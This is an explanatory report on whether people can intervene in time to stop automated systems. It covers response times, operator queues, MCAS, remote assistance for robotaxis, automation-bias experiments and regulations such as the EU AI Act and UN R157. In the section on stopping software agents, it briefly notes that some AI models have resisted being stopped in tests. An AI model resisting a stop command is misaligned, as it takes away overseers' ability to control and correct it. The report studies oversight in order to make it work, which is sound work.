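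| Speed | Time the supervisor has | Responses that come in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.6 s | 10% |
| 1.32 m/s | 5.0 s | 50% |
| 1 m/s | 7.1 s | 76% |
| 0.66 m/s | 11.4 s | 95% |

The supervisor who is nominally able to stop the truck at 1 m/s fails about one time in four. Raising the success rate from 50% to 95% requires halving the truck's speed. As with lead times, the share of responses that come in time is a better measure than the average, but it only makes sense together with the speed and distance.

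### When the assumed time is wrong

The safety of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with conventional software, depended partly on an assumed pilot reaction time. A program called MCAS, which used only one sensor at a time, pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

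The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. A Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the MCAS flight-control software on two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

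Part of the mistake was how Boeing tested the assumption. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots in the accidents had to deal with several warnings at once. MCAS could also start again five seconds after they had corrected it, so a single quick response was not enough.

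The warehouse could easily make the same mistake by testing its supervisor with one clear alert on a quiet afternoon. A realistic drill would start from a cause, such as a radio fault, and include everything else the fault sets off. The assumed response time also affects other parts of the design. If Boeing had assumed ten seconds, relying on one sensor would have been much harder to justify. If the warehouse finds that its supervisor takes 12 seconds, it can't count the supervisor as protection at 2 m/s, and the monitor has to apply the brakes.

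### Remote assistants for driverless cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how their staff assist the vehicles remotely. Their answers suggest that most of the developers don't expect remote staff to prevent collisions. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that the safety of Aurora's driverless lorries should not depend on whether a remote specialist responds. If nobody responds, the lorry is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

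Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement. The company's remote agents don't watch the cars continuously, but respond when a car requests help. A response takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo stresses that these requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions. The arrangement doesn't fully meet the second condition in TS 8200, because the car can reject an agent's advice.

Letting a car refuse remote advice can be sensible, because advice that was right three seconds ago may be wrong by the time it arrives. But being able to refuse a stop command would be a serious weakness, so an assessor should test advice and emergency commands separately. Cars also don't always reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant had given it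 wrong information.

Some companies allow limited remote control. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), but only once it is stationary. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Both are for moving a car out of the way afterwards, so neither lets anyone prevent the original accident.

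The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey focuses on latency, the time a message takes to travel between car and person. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Typical latency is 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility and 200 at Nuro. At Motional, messages take 300 milliseconds to reach the person and 80 to return to the car. The worst-case latency was 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

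There is no federal limit on these delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of none that identifies a dangerous latency for remote advice. The office is right to want worst-case figures, since a connection with a harmless average delay can still have a long one when a quick response is needed. For an intervention, though, latency is a smaller problem than the person's response time. At 13 m/s (47 km/h), a vehicle travels 1.3 metres during the extra 100 milliseconds of latency to the Philippines, and 65 metres while a person takes 5 seconds to respond.

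Waymo designed its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, without waiting for an operator to confirm it. A Cruise car also pulled over after a collision in 2023, with a woman underneath it. No remote operator could reliably understand such a scene within a second or two, so the car itself has to detect when it must stay where it is.

### Queues

A person who could respond to a machine in 5 seconds will take longer if they are already helping another one. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. This ratio is only a rough guide, because not every car is on the road at once. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help, which outsiders would need to know to calculate waiting times.

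The warehouse can do the calculation. With 20 trucks, its supervisor gets about 25 warnings an hour. If each takes s seconds to deal with and λ warnings arrive per second, the supervisor is busy for a share ρ of the time, and a new warning waits W seconds on average:

$$\rho = \lambda s \qquad W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

The formula for W assumes that warnings arrive independently, that the supervisor finishes one before turning to the next and that handling times vary widely around their average. With an average of 30 seconds per warning:

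| Trucks | Warnings per hour | Warnings that have to wait | Average wait for all warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5% | 2 s |
| 10 | 12.5 | 10% | 3 s |
| 20 | 25 | 21% | 8 s |
| 40 | 50 | 42% | 21 s |
| 80 | 100 | 83% | 150 s |

A supervisor with 20 trucks is idle almost 80% of the time but may still have no room for more, because one warning in five arrives while the supervisor is busy and then waits 38 seconds on average. If the trucks drive at 1 m/s and a worker appears 8 metres ahead, the supervisor responds in time in 76% of cases when waiting is ignored, and in about 60% when it is included. A screen that put the most urgent warning first would help, provided that the supervisor stops handling the less urgent one.

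Queues grow much faster when many machines need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power failure. If 70 agents had been free to help the 829 cars in the affected area, and every car had sent a request at the same time, each agent would have had about 12 requests. At ten seconds per request, the last car would have waited almost two minutes. Many cars would then have sent another request at the next junction where the traffic lights were out.

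Extra staff wouldn't have helped a car without a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that an earthquake or flood could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the streets. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. A disaster can therefore increase requests for help while cutting the cars off from the people who answer them.

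One remedy is to limit the number of vehicles to what the staff can handle. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are, and can add people, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Another remedy is to send a single command to the whole fleet. As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves. This replaced hundreds of interventions with one, although it could reach only the cars that still had a connection.

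### Stopping an agent halfway

A successful intervention usually ends with the truck at a standstill. It is less clear how an intervention should end for a software agent, an AI program that carries out a task in many steps, often by operating other programs. Stopping the agent partway through can leave an operation unfinished.

The warehouse might use an agent to reorganise its stock. For each pallet, the agent reserves a new shelf, deletes the pallet from the old shelf's record, sends a truck to move it, adds it to the new shelf's record and orders a replacement from the supplier.

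| Last step completed before the stop | What it leaves behind | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves the new shelf | An empty shelf that nobody can use | Yes, in seconds |
| Deletes the old record | A pallet that is missing from the records | Yes, if the agent kept a log |
| Has the truck move the pallet | A pallet on a shelf that the records show as empty | Yes, with another trip |
| Enters the new record | A move without a replacement order | Nothing to repair |
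| Orders a replacement | An order at another company | Only if the supplier agrees |

A fast stop after the third step could be dangerous. If another truck tries to put a heavy pallet on the shelf that looks empty, it may push the pallet already there off the other side. The agent would still pass all four tests in TS 25058, because it stopped correctly, quickly, reliably and in one operation.

TS 8200 defines some of the concepts that testers need here. An atomic operation is one that the system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. A transaction is a set of related operations that is atomic, consistent, isolated and durable. A database can delete the old record and enter the new one in a single transaction, so that the pallet is never missing from the records. It cannot make a truck's journey atomic, but the agent could mark both shelves as occupied until the truck reports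 that it has finished.

ISO/IEC also warn that a system can't always reverse its side effects, and name material processing and manufacturing as areas that need careful thought. If a change of state fails, they suggest the system could return to its original state and then stay there or try again. This is possible for a setting in a program, but not for a sent email or a hole drilled in the wrong place.

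Reversibility therefore needs its own measure. Testers could stop the agent after every step, and also in the middle of steps, and record what else it does after the command, whether the result is safe and how long staff need to restore the original state. A simple score would be

$$R = \frac{\text{stops after which staff could restore a safe, consistent state in time}}{\text{stops tested}}$$

where "in time" depends on the damage that an unfinished task could do. A stop that leaves the stock records wrong for an hour may be harmless at night but not during a shift. As with the fail-safe ratio, a high score can hide one disastrous case, so testers should list the irreversible steps separately. Some AI models have resisted being stopped in tests, so testers also have to check that the agent obeys the command at all.

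People are slow compared with such agents. If the stock agent completes two database steps a second, it completes about 11 in the 5.4 seconds between a problem and the supervisor's stop command taking effect. A stop button can limit the damage from reversible steps, but the agent needs the supervisor's approval before it takes an irreversible one. It could make reversible changes freely and wait for approval before it sends an order to the supplier. The time budget then becomes much easier to meet, because nothing irreversible happens while the supervisor thinks. However, every approval request joins the supervisor's queue, and an agent that sends 100 an hour will keep the supervisor from noticing the trucks.

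## Do people intervene when they should, and correctly?

A supervisor with a working stop button and plenty of time may still fail to press it, or may press it when nothing is wrong. Someone instructing a machine can also give the wrong instruction. Testers therefore need to measure whether people intervene when they should, and correctly, as well as whether they are able to.

Suppose the warehouse truck classifies its path as clear 1,000 times and is wrong 40 times. Two supervisors are each asked to check every decision on video. One watches closely, while the other reads emails and occasionally presses stop at random.

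| Outcome | Attentive supervisor | Random supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and done (stops the truck when it is wrong) | 36 | 2 |
| Needed and missed (lets it drive on when it is wrong) | 4 | 38 |
| Not needed and done (stops it when it is right) | 14 | 48 |
| Not needed and not done (lets it drive on when it is right) | 946 | 912 |

Both supervisors override the truck 50 times, so both have an override rate of 5%. An auditor who sees only that figure can't tell them apart. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the rate falls both when engineers improve the detector and when the supervisor stops paying attention.

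Two other shares are much more informative:

$$c = \frac{\text{needed and done}}{\text{all wrong decisions}} \qquad o = \frac{\text{not needed and done}}{\text{all correct decisions}}$$

The attentive supervisor catches 90% of the errors (c) and wrongly overrides 1.5% of the correct decisions (o). For the random supervisor, both figures are 5%.

The net effect on harm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

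$$\text{harm prevented} = n_e\,c\,q\,h - n_c\,o\,k$$

Here $n_e$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of wrong and correct decisions, h is the average harm from an uncorrected error, and k is the average harm from a needless override. The factor q is the share of needed interventions in which the person also does the right thing. It should be close to 1 for a stop button, but may be much lower for a command such as "go round on the left".

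Suppose that q is 1, an uncorrected error does one unit of harm, and a needless stop does a tenth of a unit because loads sometimes topple. The attentive supervisor then prevents 34.6 units of harm. The random supervisor prevents 2 units but causes 4.8, so the warehouse would be safer with no supervisor than with this one.

To make these counts, testers need to know which decisions were wrong. As with hospital alerts, they can't see what would have happened without a successful intervention, so they need simulations or recorded scenes in which they already know the right decision.

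### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required other drivers to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport accident investigators, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

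The car had acted correctly by itself, and the human assistant's answer undid that. A count of overrides could easily omit this incident, because the assistant only answered a question. Testers should therefore classify both answers and interventions as right or wrong.

The reason for the assistant's mistake is not known. Four other cars had already passed the bus by then, which may have made its signals look inactive. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. One case also can't show how often remote assistants are mistaken.

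The design of the exchange matters too, because the two possible wrong answers have very different consequences. A mistaken "yes" costs the car a short wait, while a mistaken "no" could kill a child. Suppose assistants answer 98% of such questions correctly. If the car considers it 50% likely that the signals are active, a "no" reduces the chance to 2%. But if the car was already 90% sure, the chance after a "no" is

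$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

which is far too high to drive on. A "no" from a second assistant would reduce it to about 0.4%, provided that the two don't make the same mistake because they are looking at the same unclear video.

Austin's school district has reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to update the software. In November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. To judge the update fairly, NHTSA would have to separate the incidents in which a car acted on a person's wrong answer from those in which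 it decided alone, because better bus recognition won't help if a person's answer can override it.

### Noticing errors and being willing to act

A supervisor who misses many errors may be unable to tell a dangerous scene from a harmless one, or may have suspicions but be reluctant to act on them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate these two explanations. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report one given the same evidence.

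The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(c) - z(o)$$

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. The attentive supervisor has a sensitivity of about 3.5 and the random one has 0. The next table follows a single supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 who becomes more willing to press the button.

| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | Errors caught |
|---|---|
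| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 88% |

The supervisor is no better at recognising danger in the last row than in the first. So if staff catch more errors after a manager tells them to be more careful, they may just be stopping everything more often. A sharper picture or better training could help them catch more errors without more needless stops.

Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where testers must first choose a standard of fairness. Tests of physical safety need a standard too, because if a truck passes 20 centimetres from a worker without touching them, one tester may count this as a missed intervention and another as a correct decision not to intervene.

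### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Most experiments on whether people catch AI errors come from medicine. They commonly find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

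| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

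Knowing about AI's weaknesses is not enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

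The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice had no effect on the three cases without planted errors, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

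Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an AI assistant that answers medical questions and cites sources but sometimes makes mistakes. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then read CORA's answers and sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

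CORA clearly helped the physicians. The same counts also show whether the physicians were a good check on CORA.

| Physician's final answer | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) | CORA was right (644 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 31 | 577 |
| Wrong | 61 | 67 |

The physicians avoided 34% of CORA's errors and rejected 10% of its correct answers, which gives a sensitivity of only about 0.8. If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions instead of 82.6%. Their judgement was therefore worthwhile only if CORA's errors would do more than twice as much harm, on average, as their own. That is possible, but the questions came from medical benchmarks, so the study could not measure harm to patients.

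In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* says that teams of people and AI often perform worse than the AI alone, and attributes this to how people interact with highly reliable systems. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomised trials in which physicians working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model.

These percentages do not apply directly to the truck, because a radiologist has to make a difficult judgement about a faint shadow, whereas almost anyone can recognise a worker kneeling in front of a truck if the video is clear. The supervisor is more likely to struggle with looking at the right screen at the right moment.

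### Rare errors, effort and explanations

The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, in half of the altered set of written cases and in 12.5% of the decisions with CORA. A truck fit for use would make dangerous mistakes far less often. Rarer mistakes make the supervisor's job harder, because a person who has seen 5,000 correct decisions in a row has little reason to examine the next one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. If nothing bad happens for some time, turning to other tasks can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

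Rare errors also reduce the benefit of a supervisor who stays alert. Suppose the truck is wrong only 10 times in 10,000 decisions, and the supervisor still catches 90% of errors and overrides 1.5% of correct decisions. The supervisor prevents 9 units of harm but causes about 15 through some 146 needless stops. Supervision reduces total harm only if a needless stop does less than about 6% of the harm of an uncorrected error. That is plausible for a slow truck with a stable load, but probably not for a hospital where a needless override means giving the wrong drug.

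Effort also affects whether people intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If the supervisor can let a truck continue with one click but needs five actions to stop it, the screen's design encourages them to let errors through.

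A heavy workload leaves less time to check each decision, but a light one can leave the supervisor passively monitoring for long periods. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are poorly suited to this because their attention fades. The warehouse therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the supervisor fewer trucks.

Too little time can make intervention impossible, but more time doesn't guarantee better judgement. Flawed advice misled many of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

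The evidence on whether explanations help people recognise errors is discouraging. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source CORA cited supported its answer.

| | A source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

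Good advice was more persuasive when its sources looked convincing, and apparently so was bad advice. This doesn't quite prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds, since physicians who were already unsure may have judged the sources more generously. The numbers in the bottom row are also small. But a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, points in the same direction. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

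An explanation helps people oversee an AI only if it looks worse when the AI is wrong. An outline around every person the truck has detected would meet this test, because a worker without an outline is an obvious sign of an error. A message such as "path clear, confidence 97%" would not, because it would look the same if the detector had missed the worker.

Training may work better if people practise on the mistakes of the system they will oversee. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had experienced a system's errors in training became better at identifying them later. The supervisor would then train on recorded scenes of glare, dust and kneeling workers rather than take a general course on AI.

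### Does requiring oversight give false assurance?

Many laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk AI. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that they may do more harm than good.

1. Policies allow the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition makes the algorithms safer only if people can recognise and correct their errors.
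3. The evidence suggests that people often can't.
4. The presence of a person nevertheless makes a flawed system seem acceptable, and it shifts the blame for errors from those who built or chose the system to the person overseeing it.
5. Institutions should therefore have to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that people often can't catch errors. The medical experiments support this claim, at least for advice that is hard to check. But Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, and cite studies in which operators did identify a system's errors. Concluding that people are bad at oversight in general is probably too broad, since a colleague standing beside a slow truck with a red button is a very different safeguard from a doctor reviewing a fluent but wrong diagnosis.

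The concern about blame is easier to accept. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures in such arrangements are often outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that adding a human should not deflect accountability for a system's decisions. In Austin, the assistant who said no did not decide that a single answer should be enough to send a car past a school bus, though it would be easy to blame them.

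Sterz and colleagues reply to such criticism by naming four conditions a person needs for effective oversight. The warehouse could fail to meet any of them.

| Condition | What it means | How the supervisor could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a real difference | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the danger and how to avert it | The video has frozen |
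| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out | The shift is so dull that their mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | Their bonus depends on pallets delivered |

This checklist is useful, but it only partly answers Green. The conditions require "sufficient" power and knowledge, so a person who meets them will be effective almost by definition, but Green wants institutions to demonstrate that a normal person on a normal night shift can meet them. Sterz and colleagues leave the terms vague on purpose, because different situations call for different degrees of power and knowledge, but this also lets employers declare their own arrangements good enough.

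Gaube and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the four conditions, accept much of the criticism, including that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems interact. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do next than about the facts. Defenders of oversight want to improve it, while Green wants proof that it works before anyone relies on it, and these aims are compatible if the improvements are tested.

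One way to use people better is to consult them only when the AI is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a model offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the model acts alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and for some tasks this gives more accurate decisions. The method also spares people from watching thousands of correct decisions, but it can't help with errors the model makes confidently. Consulting a person may also not be enough, since the car in the Austin incident did so when it was unsure.

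### Planted errors and freedom to stop

Planted errors would provide the kind of proof Green asks for. Airport security has long used software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The warehouse could show its supervisor a recorded scene in which the detector missed a worker, and intercept any stop command so that no real truck brakes.

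Without such tests, the warehouse would learn very little. If the truck makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 decisions and the supervisor checks 100 decisions a day, the supervisor would face a real error only two or three times in a working year. Ten planted errors a month would give 120 results a year. Testers would also need to count needless stops in ordinary scenes.

Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which gives the supervisor a reason to keep looking. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue. If the warehouse runs them for a month to satisfy an assessor and then stops, the supervisor's attention may fade again. The planted scenes also have to be as difficult as real ones, because an obvious fake, such as a cartoon figure pasted into the aisle, would mostly test whether the supervisor is watching at all.

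People who notice an error also need to feel free to act on it. Gaube and colleagues list authority and willingness among the conditions for intervention, and warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. Accountability can encourage or discourage intervention. According to Sterz and colleagues, people may pay more attention if they expect to have to explain their decisions, but may also let a bad output stand if overriding it means filing a report.

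In signal detection terms, penalties for needless stops change response bias but not sensitivity. The supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 who wrongly stops the truck in 5% of harmless scenes catches 64% of the truck's errors. If reprimands reduce the wrongful stops to 1%, the supervisor catches only 37%. Managers will see that needless stops have fallen by four fifths, but they will need planted errors to discover the drop in detection.

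The warehouse could ask staff to explain a random sample of their decisions, including decisions to let the truck continue, so that stopping a truck creates no more paperwork than doing nothing. It could also promise not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and check whether staff believe the promise by comparing how often they stop trucks in equally dangerous planted scenes on busy and quiet days. If they stop far fewer on busy days, they are probably protecting the delivery schedule or are too busy to look.

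## What do laws and sector rules require?

A warehouse that plants errors to test its supervisor and promises not to punish needless stops is probably doing more than the law requires. Laws and official guidance set three kinds of requirement. Some set a numerical limit, such as 4 seconds for a warning to become stronger. Others require a function, such as a stop button, without specifying how fast it must work. Others state only an aim, such as freedom from unreasonable risk, and leave the manufacturer to show that its product achieves it.

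| Rule and status | Fail-safe behaviour | Hazard warning | Intervention by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: binding, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Aim: resilience to faults, with fail-safe plans as one option | Aim: overseers can detect anomalies | Function: a stop that ends in a safe state |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping: in force since 2021 | Numbers: a wait of at least 10 s, then braking that normally stays within 4 m/s² | Number: a stronger warning within 4 s | Function: the driver can steer or brake to take over |
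| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on automated driving: voted through in June 2026 | Function: the vehicle reaches a "mitigated risk condition" | Function: a takeover request, if the vehicle relies on a user | Function: a check that this user is ready |
| EU Machinery Regulation: applies from 20 January 2027 | Aim: faults in the controls create no hazard | Function: a signal when a fault in an unsupervised machine endangers people | Function: an emergency stop, and remote supervision of some mobile machines |
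| US guidance on closed-loop medical devices, 2023: not binding | Function: a fallback mode | Function: notice of the change of mode | Aim: staff are ready to take over |
| European aviation proposals, from November 2025: not yet binding | Aim: assurance that the learned part is trustworthy | Aim: outputs that people understand | Aim: people and AI work together effectively |
| Joint government guidance on AI in industrial control, December 2025: not binding | Function: fail-safe mechanisms | Function: monitoring of the AI | Aim: people stay responsible for safety |

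Almost all the numbers come from a regulation about keeping a car in its lane on a motorway.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is vague about fail-safe behaviour. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as something a redundant design "may include". A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) could therefore omit a fail-safe plan if it made the system resilient in another way.

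The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and interpret and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

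Article 14 refers to a halt "in a safe state", so if the warehouse truck is high-risk, a button that stops it across a fire exit isn't good enough. But the article doesn't define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching one. When the truck is travelling at 2 m/s with a worker 8 metres ahead, the supervisor has 2.6 seconds to respond and usually needs about 5. An assessor could argue that a stop button is not effective oversight in that situation. The manufacturer could answer that the button works perfectly, and the Act contains no figure that would settle the dispute.

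Article 14 is even weaker on warnings. It requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but doesn't expressly require the system to raise an alarm. A supervisor who has to spot a problem on a screen showing 20 trucks may count as able to detect it.

Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. A training leaflet might meet this requirement but may do little to prevent the bias, since flawed advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. A requirement to measure how many planted errors overseers catch would be much harder to satisfy with documents alone.

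Article 14 contains only one numerical requirement. When a high-risk system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who simply trusts the first adds little protection.

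In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### The European standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are writing the detail that Article 14 lacks. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards to guide compliance testing were still in development, and they still are.

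Part 3 of the planned standard, prEN 18229, covers human oversight. Part 1 covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. Germany's standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is promising. It divides oversight into review after the event, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring, and lists clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state. If the final text requires manufacturers to compare the reaction timeframe with the time to harm, it will supply the deadline missing from the Act.

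Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as the truck at 2 m/s. A manufacturer that admitted that intervention was infeasible would have to protect the worker in some other way. Until the standard is ready, companies can use official advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

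Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules, and some of these are far more exact. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h. The system may be active only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver can do other things, such as use the car's screen, but has to take over on request. If the system detects an unexpected problem, this is what happens:

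1. It immediately asks the driver to take over, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration.
2. Within 4 seconds it makes the warning stronger. By then the warning must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary.
3. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may start at once.
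4. It slows the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Harder braking is allowed for very short periods or after a severe failure.
5. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input.

At a constant 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. When a handover is known in advance, such as at a motorway exit, the system must issue its request early enough to stop the car before that point if nobody responds. Unless the car slows down during the wait, the system must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres ahead.

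Ten seconds is too short for some drivers to take over. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 25.7 seconds, by which time this car could already have stopped. Safety doesn't depend on such drivers responding in time, because the car keeps driving while it waits and then stops by itself. The clause sets 10 seconds as the minimum wait and sets no maximum, so it gives drivers some time to respond but doesn't guarantee other road users a prompt stop.

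The car must also check that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement. Without them, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. If a driver loses consciousness just after giving both signs, 55 seconds could pass before the car begins its manoeuvre: 30 for the signs to expire, 15 for the warning and 10 for the takeover request. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometres in that time.

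In the Cruise collision, the car stopped after 1.78 seconds and moved off again almost at once with a woman underneath. Regulation 157 did not apply to Cruise's driverless cars in California. If it had, and if the pull-over had counted as a minimum risk manoeuvre under the regulation's wording, the first standstill would have ended the manoeuvre, and the car would have had to stay put and wait for a person. The drawback of this requirement is that a car that has stopped in a bad place can't move to a better one by itself.

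The regulation also allows a car to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it has a chance of reaching the hard shoulder. It sets no numerical criterion for choosing a stopping place, only the aim of minimising risk "under the given circumstances".

Drivers can override the system by steering, or by braking harder than it does, but the car may weaken or suppress an input that would itself cause an imminent collision. This is sensible if a startled driver wrenches the wheel towards a lorry, but it means the car sometimes makes the final decision. Testers therefore have to check that the car suppresses dangerous inputs without blocking useful ones.

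These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. A later supplement concerns lane changes and terminology, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a summary by a service that tracks vehicle rules. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation.

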